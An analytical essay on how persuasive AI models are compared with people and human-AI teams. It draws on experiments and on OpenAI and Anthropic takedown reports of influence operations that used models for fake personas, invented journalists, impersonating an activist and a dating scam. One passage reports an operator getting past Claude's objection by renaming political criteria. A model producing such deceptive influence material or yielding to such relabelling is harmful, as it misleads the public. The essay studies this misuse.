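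An earlier experiment suggests a different explanation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into right or wrong answers. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn it for successful persuasion. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was about 10 percentage points when arguing for wrong answers and 3.5 points when arguing for right ones.

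Liu, Salvi and colleagues linked the model's advantage to words of total conviction, such as "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues checked their own conversations and found that such words did not explain their result. The difference may come from the tasks, since someone guessing at a trivia question has reason to follow a confident partner, while someone with a settled view on a policy may need arguments.

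Models do not outperform people in every comparison. In a follow-up to the quiz experiment, DeepSeek v3 did no better overall than the human persuaders, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between models and people, but it pooled only a handful of studies, all older than the 2026 experiments.

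### Donations and the months afterwards

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether models could get people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and had them compete against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. The model was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, each of the 2,888 listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

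Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The model persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations. AppcoUK's own figures support this, since its 22,583 donors gave an average of about £36 each, far more than anyone could give in the experiment. The canvassers also had to type to strangers who were taking a paid survey, so they may have been able to use little of what they had learned in 10,000 conversations.

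In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again. Among those who answered the policy questions a second time, the models' effect had fallen to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The models' lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

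An operator who wants a lasting change may therefore have to keep talking to the same people. In that case, keeping their trust over many conversations could matter more than being a few points more persuasive in the first one.

### The missing group

These experiments measured people alone and models alone, but not people using a model during a conversation. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until the listener had replied. These rules allowed a clean comparison between people and models, but they also excluded people working with models, the arrangement an influence operation would be most likely to use.

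The coached debaters come closest to a human-AI team, but they had to work alone once the conversation began. Coaching can teach someone which arguments work, but it can't enable them to produce 294 words in under a second. The 4.1 pp gap therefore shows how far a trained person is behind the AI, but it doesn't directly measure uplift or synergy.

Still, the results give a reason to think people would hinder the model. If the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver quickly, anyone between it and the listener will slow it down. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that powerful organisations could use such AI to "substitute for, rather than merely supplement," the professional persuaders in their text-based campaigns.

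How much an operator would slow the model depends on what the operator does. Someone who retypes or rewrites every reply would bring the model down to roughly human speed and length, and would probably lose most of its lead. Someone who just reads each reply and presses a button to send it would keep all 294 words, which take about 74 seconds to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. The listener would have to wait but would receive just as many claims. If claims are what persuade, this team might do almost as well as the model alone, as long as the listener didn't get bored and leave.

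An operator who shortens the replies falls somewhere in between. The AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 pp when it went from 37 claims to 12. If the lost claims explain the whole drop, and each halving of the number of claims lowers the effect by the same amount, that amount is about 2.6 pp. An operator who cut a third of the claims, from 37 to 25, would then lose about 1.5 pp. To make up for this, the operator's judgement about which claims to keep would have to add more than that. This might be possible. At equal speed and length, the coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI, so their judgement about what to say was presumably no worse.

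Checking facts, on the other hand, would do little to help the operator persuade people. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally associated with persuasion. An editor who deleted every false claim without replacing it would probably make the AI less persuasive. An honest campaign might accept that loss, but an influence operation has little reason to.

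The larger drawback of supervision is that it limits how many conversations a model can hold. Reading six replies of 294 words each takes more than seven minutes, so a worker who did nothing else could check about eight conversations an hour. A model working alone can hold thousands at once. If an operation could find enough listeners to use that capacity, it would persuade far fewer people with supervision than without it, even if the worker made each conversation twice as persuasive.

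### What other human-AI teams suggest

Without a direct test, the best guide is how well people and AI work together on other tasks. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When the person was better alone, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better alone, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

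| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who were bad at spotting fake reviews still gained from the AI, but they overruled it at the wrong times.

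Since models now beat expert persuaders in text, this pattern predicts that a person working with a model will be less persuasive in live conversation than the model alone. Another of the review's findings suggests the opposite. Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose between fixed options, but gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was not statistically significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the loss.

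Live persuasion is a creative task when the operator writes replies with the model, and a decision task when the operator only approves or rejects them. In the review, whether the person or the model was stronger mattered more than the type of task, so a loss seems more likely overall. But the review covers experiments published up to June 2023, and only about a tenth of its results came from creative tasks.

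The closest experiment with a newer model concerns bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played trading games in groups of three, exchanging coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each player tried three kinds of help from an AI that was better at the game than people were: an "advisor" that suggested offers, a "coach" that commented on the player's own offer, and a "delegate" that made offers by itself. Players could also ignore the help and act alone.

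Only the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. The AI's offers were better than the players' in every version of the game, but players with an advisor or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions. Zhu and colleagues call this the "human filter". Players still liked the advisor best, with 44% preferring it and 19% preferring the delegate.

If persuaders behave the same way, they could achieve much less with a model than the model could alone, and they might resist handing over control. But the experiment measured what the whole group gained from trade, whereas a propagandist wants to win someone over, possibly at that person's expense. The players were also beginners, and a professional who saw the results of hundreds of conversations might learn when to stop interfering.

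On some tasks, people and AI do better together than either does alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups did best because people and AI made different mistakes that cancelled out. This works because a group can combine several independent diagnoses. In a conversation only one reply can go out, so the operator would have to recognise the model's mistake before sending it.

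### Where a person might still add something

The 2026 experiments tested strangers in short, typed conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better in other settings, for instance when the persuader is a friend or a doctor. Messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and the model's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders the listener already trusts. A campaign that asked its supporters to message their friends, with a model suggesting the words, would combine the model's arguments with an existing relationship. A model-only test would have a serious gap because it could not measure the effect of that combination.

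Most influence operations use fake accounts, which start without such relationships and would have to build them over time. The quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggests that models may be worse at this than people. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points at the first question and fell by about one point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

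One possible reason is that quiz takers trusted a model less after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. They then followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Catching a human persuader made almost no difference. Another possible reason is that the models' repeated sentence patterns made their persuasion easier to notice. An operator could help with both problems by vetoing implausible claims and varying the style. But answering ten questions in one sitting is very different from a relationship that lasts for weeks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date.

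Speech could also favour people, because it removes much of the model's speed advantage. At a normal pace of about 150 words a minute, 294 words take almost two minutes to say, and few listeners would sit through that. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a small test in which a model tried to persuade 24 people by voice, with each audio clip limited to 30 seconds, or about 75 words. The model was significantly more persuasive than a control conversation. The test had no human persuaders, so it shows only that models can persuade in speech.

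*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers on real phone calls to people who had fallen behind on loan payments. The AI callers were much less effective. When people took over from the AI six days after the missed payment, they closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less than those called only by people. The calls predate current voice models, so the gap may have narrowed since, but they tested a much bigger request than a change of opinion or a few pence.

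Live sales chats suggest that experienced staff can match an AI model in text too. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. On 20 websites, 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with Javo made a purchase or booking, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with the site's own staff. Javo cost 1.8% as much per conversation. In a separate comparison on 100 websites, it did about a fifth better than a general-purpose frontier model, so that model might well have done worse than the staff. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo, which is a reason for caution, though a win over the staff would have been more flattering to the company than a tie. Sales staff know their products and talk to people who already want to buy something, so the result may not apply to arguing with a stranger about politics.

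People may also be better at deciding whom to talk to. A local organiser may know which neighbours are undecided and which will never change their minds. But models can also learn to judge when a conversation is hopeless. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an AI system that reads sales calls as they happen and decides when the salesperson should give up. More than 94% of the 11,627 calls in the data failed, and salespeople tended to stay on the line too long. The researchers estimate that following the system's decisions would raise sales by over 30%, because staff could spend the time saved on better prospects.

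### Trials of live assistance

The evidence lacks a comparison of persuaders working with and without a model's help during the conversation. Companies already use models to help customer service workers in this way. *Generative AI at Work* studied 5,172 support workers as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during customer chats, which the workers could edit or ignore. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

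If persuasion works like customer support, a model would help an amateur propagandist most and might make an expert a little worse. But persuasion may differ, because a voter with a firm opinion may not want the conversation to succeed the way a customer with a broken product does. The customer-support assistant was also built on GPT-3, so even the best workers might gain from a current model.

An ongoing trial registered by Bloom and Moore (2026), *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, comes closer to persuasion. It covers thousands of sales and support workers at a large technology company, which randomly gave some of them AI tools, including an assistant that listens to calls and makes suggestions as the customer talks. The main outcomes include how often workers make a pitch and how often they win the sale. The trial has not reported results, and no completed trial appears to have tested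 people using a current model to persuade someone live.

When the results arrive, they will measure only the uplift. No group of customers talks to the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the company would have sold more without the staff.

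## What exposed influence operations used people and models for

Outside controlled trials, AI companies regularly catch people using models in influence operations. When a company finds an operation on its service, it bans the accounts and may publish a takedown report describing who the users seemed to be, what they asked the model for and where the results appeared. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

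Investigators can read an operator's prompts, sometimes before the operator has published anything, and then search the internet for text that matches the model's answers. They know much less about the work staff do without the model, because they learn of it only when an operator mentions it in a prompt or it leaves public traces.

### People and chatbots in one workflow

The most detailed description of people and chatbots sharing a job concerns a scam, not an influence operation. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on Date Bait, a fake dating service for Indonesian men that scammers very likely ran from Cambodia. A victim passed through five stages:

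1. Staff used ChatGPT to write advertisements and paid to show them to men with an interest in luxury.
2. The advertisement led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what kind of woman the man wanted to meet and sent him on to Telegram.
3. On Telegram, staff using ChatGPT and automated replies together kept up the flirtation and introduced him to fake dating sites.
4. A "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to pay for a series of tasks.
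5. The scammers tried to collect one last, larger payment, and then blocked him.

The chatbot dealt with strangers, most of whom would presumably never pay, while the staff concentrated on men who had already shown interest. This division of work makes sense if, as in the live conversations discussed earlier, a worker who reads every message can handle only a few conversations at a time. The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of men at once and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. The company thought the targeted advertisements were a key reason men responded.

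ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and wrote daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay. Both tasks helped the business run, but a persuasion test would not measure them because neither involves persuading anyone.

### Planning and research

OpenAI banned a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on China's "cyber special operations." The staff behind these operations did not need ChatGPT to plan their campaigns. According to one report, 300 operators worked on influence campaigns in the user's province alone, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere.

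In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user's draft had six parts, including negative comments, complaints from fake foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a status report on the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead anyway and covered five of the six parts.

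The refusal may have changed little, because the user already had a plan and the teams had other models. According to one monthly report, the teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese language models that people can run on their own computers, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. Better planning might not have helped much either. The campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each, and its most viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

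Much of the wider Chinese effort aimed to intimidate or silence critics rather than change minds. The status reports described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and operators posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident. Operators also said they had posted abuse at another dissident, Hui Bo, until he argued back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm why. If the complaints caused the restriction, this was a clearer success than anything the campaign against Takaichi achieved, but no measure of persuasion would detect it.

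Other operators relied on models more heavily for planning. Anthropic banned three accounts whose users worked in or for Iranian state propaganda bodies. These users had Claude write campaign plans, manuals, systems of invented personas and databases of people to target. Another user, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, kept the operation's aims in a standing instruction file that Claude followed across hundreds of sessions. For this user, Claude also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic describes that testimony as delivered in its overview, but writes in its account of the case that it could not confirm that the material reached its intended audience.

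Operators also used models to help choose their audiences. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a system for profiling voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies from census and electoral data. An operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, collected posts from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and history of arrest. Experiments assign messages to people at random, so model scores don't measure any advantage from choosing the audience well.

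### Drafting and translation

Operators used models for writing and translation in nearly every case, and people usually decided the message before they opened the chatbot. In Kenya, one operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 posts that sounded as if ordinary citizens had written them. The posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and described the opposition as falling apart. The operator used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic concluded that Claude mainly contributed volume and the appearance of authenticity.

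Some operations had several layers of staff. An account that OpenAI named No Bell, probably in Russia, produced articles and social media posts about African politics. The user sometimes pasted in edits and detailed feedback in Russian, which they said came from their manager. An employee was still passing on the manager's instructions, whereas CSET's researchers had imagined managers instructing a machine directly. The articles ran on African news sites, many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a Norwegian doctorate. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists.

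Trolling Stone, the operation in Argentina whose articles appeared on regional news sites, involved people in several countries. A user in Pakistan with links to a for-hire business prompted ChatGPT in English, while others, very likely in Armenia and Uruguay, prompted it mainly in Russian. They used it to write articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish defending Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested as an alleged cult leader. Most of the comments were replies to the operation's own articles, which made the articles look more popular than they were.

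Professional journalists used models too. Anthropic banned four people who used Claude as a sub-editor for Russian state media. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. Another wrote captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television. These users already worked under editors and had an audience. One of their Telegram posts had about 2,000 views, and at least one other item was broadcast.

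At the other extreme, LKM Company, a French advertising agency, had Claude write and rewrite stories for about 70 fake local news sites. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes slanted one story in opposite political directions for different readers. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator at a time. The program ran with little supervision and produced at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024.

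### Personas, posting and replies

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that pretended to be other people. The users behind the first, which OpenAI called Data Center Bandwagon, probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comics in which supposed Americans complained that AI data centres were raising their electricity bills. Accounts on X then posted this material with links to real news stories on the subject.

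The same users, posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, also had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, hoping that a former Chinese police officer living there would speak about the failures of American policy. A single successful message could have reached more people through the YouTuber's audience than all their comments did, but OpenAI doesn't report that any succeeded.

The other group, Tech and Tariffs, wanted comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs. Its users told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and leave out anything that suggested China or Xi Jinping. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Most of their posts drew little or no response.

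In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed an operation in which ChatGPT did only a small part of the writing. The users, very likely in Russia, promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts in Israel. They used ChatGPT to write social media posts, reply to real users on Substack and design logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

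The institute's website made the operation look authoritative, and none of the articles on it came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. A study of migration, for example, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The website also published a ranking of countries by "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

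The operators didn't use ChatGPT even where it would have helped. An article about Germany mentioned the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Germans called their governing parties the traffic-light coalition after the parties' colours. Any current chatbot would have corrected this, and the operators had access to one. A test of the model could show that it writes perfect English, but not that its users would leave in a mistake like this.

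Two operations gave models more control over how accounts behaved. In the "influence-as-a-service" business that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude ran more than 100 personas for paying clients. It wrote what they said and decided when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral.

The Iranian exiles went further and had Claude impersonate a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to a model. An operator who impersonates someone's friend benefits from that friendship as well as from the model's arguments. Anthropic does not report whether any contacts changed their minds. People still supervised the wider operation, with a committee approving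 material and staff correcting it.

### Code and office work

The Data Center Bandwagon users asked ChatGPT for code to automatically log in and manage interactions on several platforms. The Turkish company used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build control panels for about a thousand fake accounts. One request for such a program can affect every later post, so counting prompts would understate its importance.

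Some operators used models to manage their staff. A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic ran a daily news operation through Radio Lengo Songo, a station that Russia's Wagner mercenary group had created. Claude wrote scripts and posts for the operation, as well as employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator scored employees' articles against criteria that Claude had written and asked Claude which employees to keep or dismiss. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and continued.

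Internal reports have been especially useful to investigators. Without them, investigators might have known nothing about the Chinese campaign against Takaichi, because ChatGPT had refused to plan it and the posts OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models.

### Invented journalists and a fake research centre

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October 2026, describes two operations that reached established news outlets. One, which OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, originated in Iran and resembled a business that runs campaigns for clients. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They also used ChatGPT to write their pitches to editors. Almost 100 articles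 appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Mina (2026) found in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that a small Florida newspaper had printed a column by one of the invented writers, Ervin B. Hoskins.

The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which drew few views or replies. One of the outlets that ran their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though not all of them would have seen an article. This difference in audience is similar to the one between the Fish Food accounts, where the same model wrote for audiences of very different sizes.

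This operation suggests that models can help with distribution, although Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told NPR in 2024 that AI did not help operators overcome their main challenge, getting material in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). An editor who reads pitches controls access to an audience, and may turn down a writer whose English is poor. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the model's language looked authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled with this a few years ago. The evidence is weaker for Daily Kos, where Hoskins also posted, because anyone can publish in its community section without an editor's review.

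The Russian operation, Dark Clark, targeted Latin America. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and people did most of the other work. The operators appear to have controlled a research centre through an invented woman named Mia Clark, and the centre recruited local staff who did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was the staff's own research. ChatGPT also produced some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

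The most successful deception by Dark Clark's operators was an email. They claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The politician's reaction made Dark Clark the most far-reaching operation OpenAI had disrupted. The idea depended on knowing what would anger Poles, and the email didn't need to be especially persuasive.

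### The operations compared

OpenAI reported the ChatGPT cases in the table, and Anthropic reported the Claude cases. The last column gives each case's category on the six-point Breakout Scale, or other figures where the company gave no rating.

| Operation | Model | Main uses of the model | Work by people or other tools | Reach found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, against Takaichi | ChatGPT | Status reports; refused to plan | Planning, memes, posting | At most 108 views for a meme |
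| No Bell, Africa | ChatGPT, some Gemini | Articles, posts | Manager's edits | Low 4 |
| Trolling Stone, Argentina | ChatGPT | Articles, comments, translation | Running Facebook pages | Low 4 |
| Data Center Bandwagon | ChatGPT | Comments, comics, code, reports | Strategy, accounts | Little or none |
| Tech and Tariffs | ChatGPT | Comments, cartoons, reports | Accounts | 1 |
| Burke Institute | ChatGPT | Posts, replies, logos | Website, copied articles | Low 3 |
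| Bogus Bylines | ChatGPT | Articles, pitches, comments | Choosing outlets | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Dark Clark | ChatGPT | Mostly internal reports | Local researchers, deception | 5 |
| Central African radio | Claude | Scripts, contracts, scoring staff | Talking points, broadcasting | 4 |
| French advertising agency | Claude | 8,913 articles | Websites, accounts | 2 |
| Malaysian voter platform | Claude | Code, profiling, rewriting news | Voter data, seeking clients | 2 |
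| Russian state media | Claude | Sub-editing, translation | Editors, broadcasting | From 2,000 views to television |
| Iranian state bodies | Claude | Plans, manuals, personas | Activists, paid promotion | 3 |
| Bangladesh | Claude | Headlines, false stories | One operator; other software for video | 3 |
| Iranian exiles | Claude | Impersonation, profiling, posts | Approval committee, broadcasting | 2 |
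| Kenya | Claude | Batches of 50 posts | Message, hashtags | 1 |
| Emirati campaign | Claude | Briefs, testimony, profiles | Funding, choice of targets | 3 |

In most of these cases, people chose the aim and supplied the money and the outlet, while a model did much of the writing and office work. Two important exceptions are that Claude held conversations for the Iranian exiles and that the program in Bangladesh needed its operator only occasionally. But no operation consisted of a model persuading people by itself, as in a model-only test. The table also shows that many operators used the model for tasks other than persuasion, such as writing code, making personnel decisions and preparing reports for the boss.

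The operations that used AI most heavily did not get the highest ratings. Dark Clark reached Category 5, although OpenAI saw it using ChatGPT mainly for reports. The French agency published thousands of articles written by Claude and stayed in Category 2. Reach probably depended on established outlets. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's finding that, among the 30 operations, those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This pattern is partly true by definition, because an operation enters Category 4 when mainstream media amplify it.

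### What the companies can't see

Each company sees only its own service, and operators move between services. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write instructions for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had already caught under the name A2Z. OpenAI (2025) also found that the people behind Stop News, apparently the work of a Russian marketing company, had tried to make videos with other companies' tools, but OpenAI could not tell which tools they ended up using.

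Open models that run on the operator's own computers are even harder to observe. OpenAI knows about the Chinese teams' experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen only because someone pasted the reports into ChatGPT. A careful team that used only its own computers would not appear in any AI company's report, unless its public posts gave it away. Dark Clark's operators may also have written material with another model that OpenAI could not see, so they may have relied on people less than OpenAI's evidence suggests.

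Operators who use a commercial model heavily are probably easier to catch, which would bias the reported cases in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 operations use ChatGPT, 20 of them for nearly everything and 80 only for an occasional translation. If OpenAI catches half of the heavy users but one in twenty of the light users, it will report on 10 heavy users and 4 light ones. Heavy users would make up 71% of the reported cases but 20% of all operations. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The share of reported operations that used a model for some task therefore can't be assumed to match the share among all operations.

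The low reach of most operations is hard to interpret too. OpenAI (2025) found that tweets from Storm-2035, an Iranian operation, typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes. That is a failure if the accounts had been trying for months. But Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so we can't tell from their reach what they could have achieved with another year.

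Evidence of success often comes from the operators, who have reasons to exaggerate. The Turkish company's control panel showed millions of views for a Malaysian official, but the company was selling the system. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, which is why OpenAI looked for independent news reports about the school. Admissions of failure are more believable. The Chinese user reported that fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts had spread widely, and had little to gain by understating the number.

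The companies have interests as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. OpenAI could see that the audiences were small, but not how large they would have been without ChatGPT. OpenAI was one of the targets of the campaign described in its June 2026 report, and it has a commercial interest in the data centres that the Chinese comments attacked. Despite these interests, it found no evidence of meaningful spread, which makes that finding easier to trust than its claims about the campaign's strategic importance.

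### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic tries to describe what a model adds by defining uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and considering it in terms of speed, scale and depth. The definition comes from the hacking section of its report, where Anthropic can at least give times and counts. One group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud system in about three hours, and one person broke into at least 14 organisations. Depth is defined less precisely, but seems to cover how far into a target's systems an attacker can get and how much specialist knowledge the model supplies.

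For influence operations, Anthropic gives no such measurements. It rates how far the material spread and describes the model's contribution in words. It says Claude raised each state media employee's output "well beyond what they could produce unaided", and that the Iranian documents would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Both judgements are plausible, but Anthropic did not observe the same people working without Claude.

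The French agency's 8,913 articles show how much it produced, but not how much Claude added. A writer who could rewrite ten articles a day would need about 890 working days to match that output, and the agency would also have needed people who could write in some 20 languages. Claude's uplift in throughput was very large compared with that, but it may have been small compared with what the agency could have done with an open model. If hardly anyone read the articles, the uplift in people persuaded was close to zero on either comparison.

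Takedown reports lack the comparison group needed to estimate uplift. In the Takaichi case, ChatGPT refused and the operators had to manage without its plan, but there was no matching campaign that ChatGPT agreed to plan, so the refusal does not provide a natural experiment.

### One website before and after it adopted a model

*Generative propaganda*, a study by Wack and colleagues, comes closer to measuring uplift than any takedown report. It compares the output of DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, before and after the site began using a language model to produce articles.

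After adopting the model, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the newer articles were about as persuasive as the older ones. This matches the assumption in Musser's cost model that a usable post from a language model is worth as much as one written by a person.

The DCWeekly study compares the same people before and after they began using a model, so it doesn't have to compare foreign propagandists with American volunteers. But it has no similar site that kept working without a model. If the owners hired more staff or found more money at about the same time, some of the increase in articles would have happened anyway. The news also changed between the two periods, which could have affected the articles' subjects and persuasiveness. The survey can't show whether the additional articles found any readers of their own.

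## How much of the laboratory effect survives in the field

Participants in the DCWeekly survey read the articles because researchers recruited them to. An influence operation can't make people read its material, so experiments like this probably overstate the material's effect in ordinary life. The cause of the gap matters as much as its size. If models persuade less well outside a survey, evaluators need more realistic tests of models. If people ignore the message, the operator's ability to find an audience matters more than anything a model test measures.

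The best evidence comes from field experiments, which are randomised tests in everyday settings. Political scientists have run many of them on campaign methods, but hardly any involve AI.

### Why paid experiments find larger effects

Paid participants have to attend to what they are shown. Chen and colleagues (2025) note that their survey participants had to watch the campaign video and were told to watch it carefully. When the same video runs as a YouTube advertisement, viewers can look away until it ends.

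People who sign up for surveys may also be easier to persuade. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that anyone willing to take part probably doesn't hold their view very strongly. Chen and colleagues saw some sign of this in their chat data, where users from the survey website Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who had clicked on an advertisement.

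Most experiments measure opinions within minutes, before the effect has had time to fade. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points over about ten months. Also, nobody argues for the other side during the survey, whereas voters in an election hear so many competing arguments that seeing a campaign message once has little effect, according to *On or off topic?*, a study of targeted political advertising.

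In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message from the same model. An operation that publishes posts should therefore expect them to be about a third less persuasive than conversations with the same model, even if people read them in full.

Journals are more likely to publish large, clear effects than small or uncertain ones, so the average published effect can be too high even if every experiment is sound. The recent AI experiments are less vulnerable to this publication bias because they have thousands of participants and the researchers registered their plans in advance.

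### Persuasion in the field before AI

Publication bias can cause most of a gap that looks like lost attention. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared academic studies of nudges with trials that two American "nudge units" ran for governments. Nudges are small changes, such as a reminder or a reworded letter, that encourage people to do something. The average nudge raised the share of people who did it by 8.7 percentage points in the academic studies and 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

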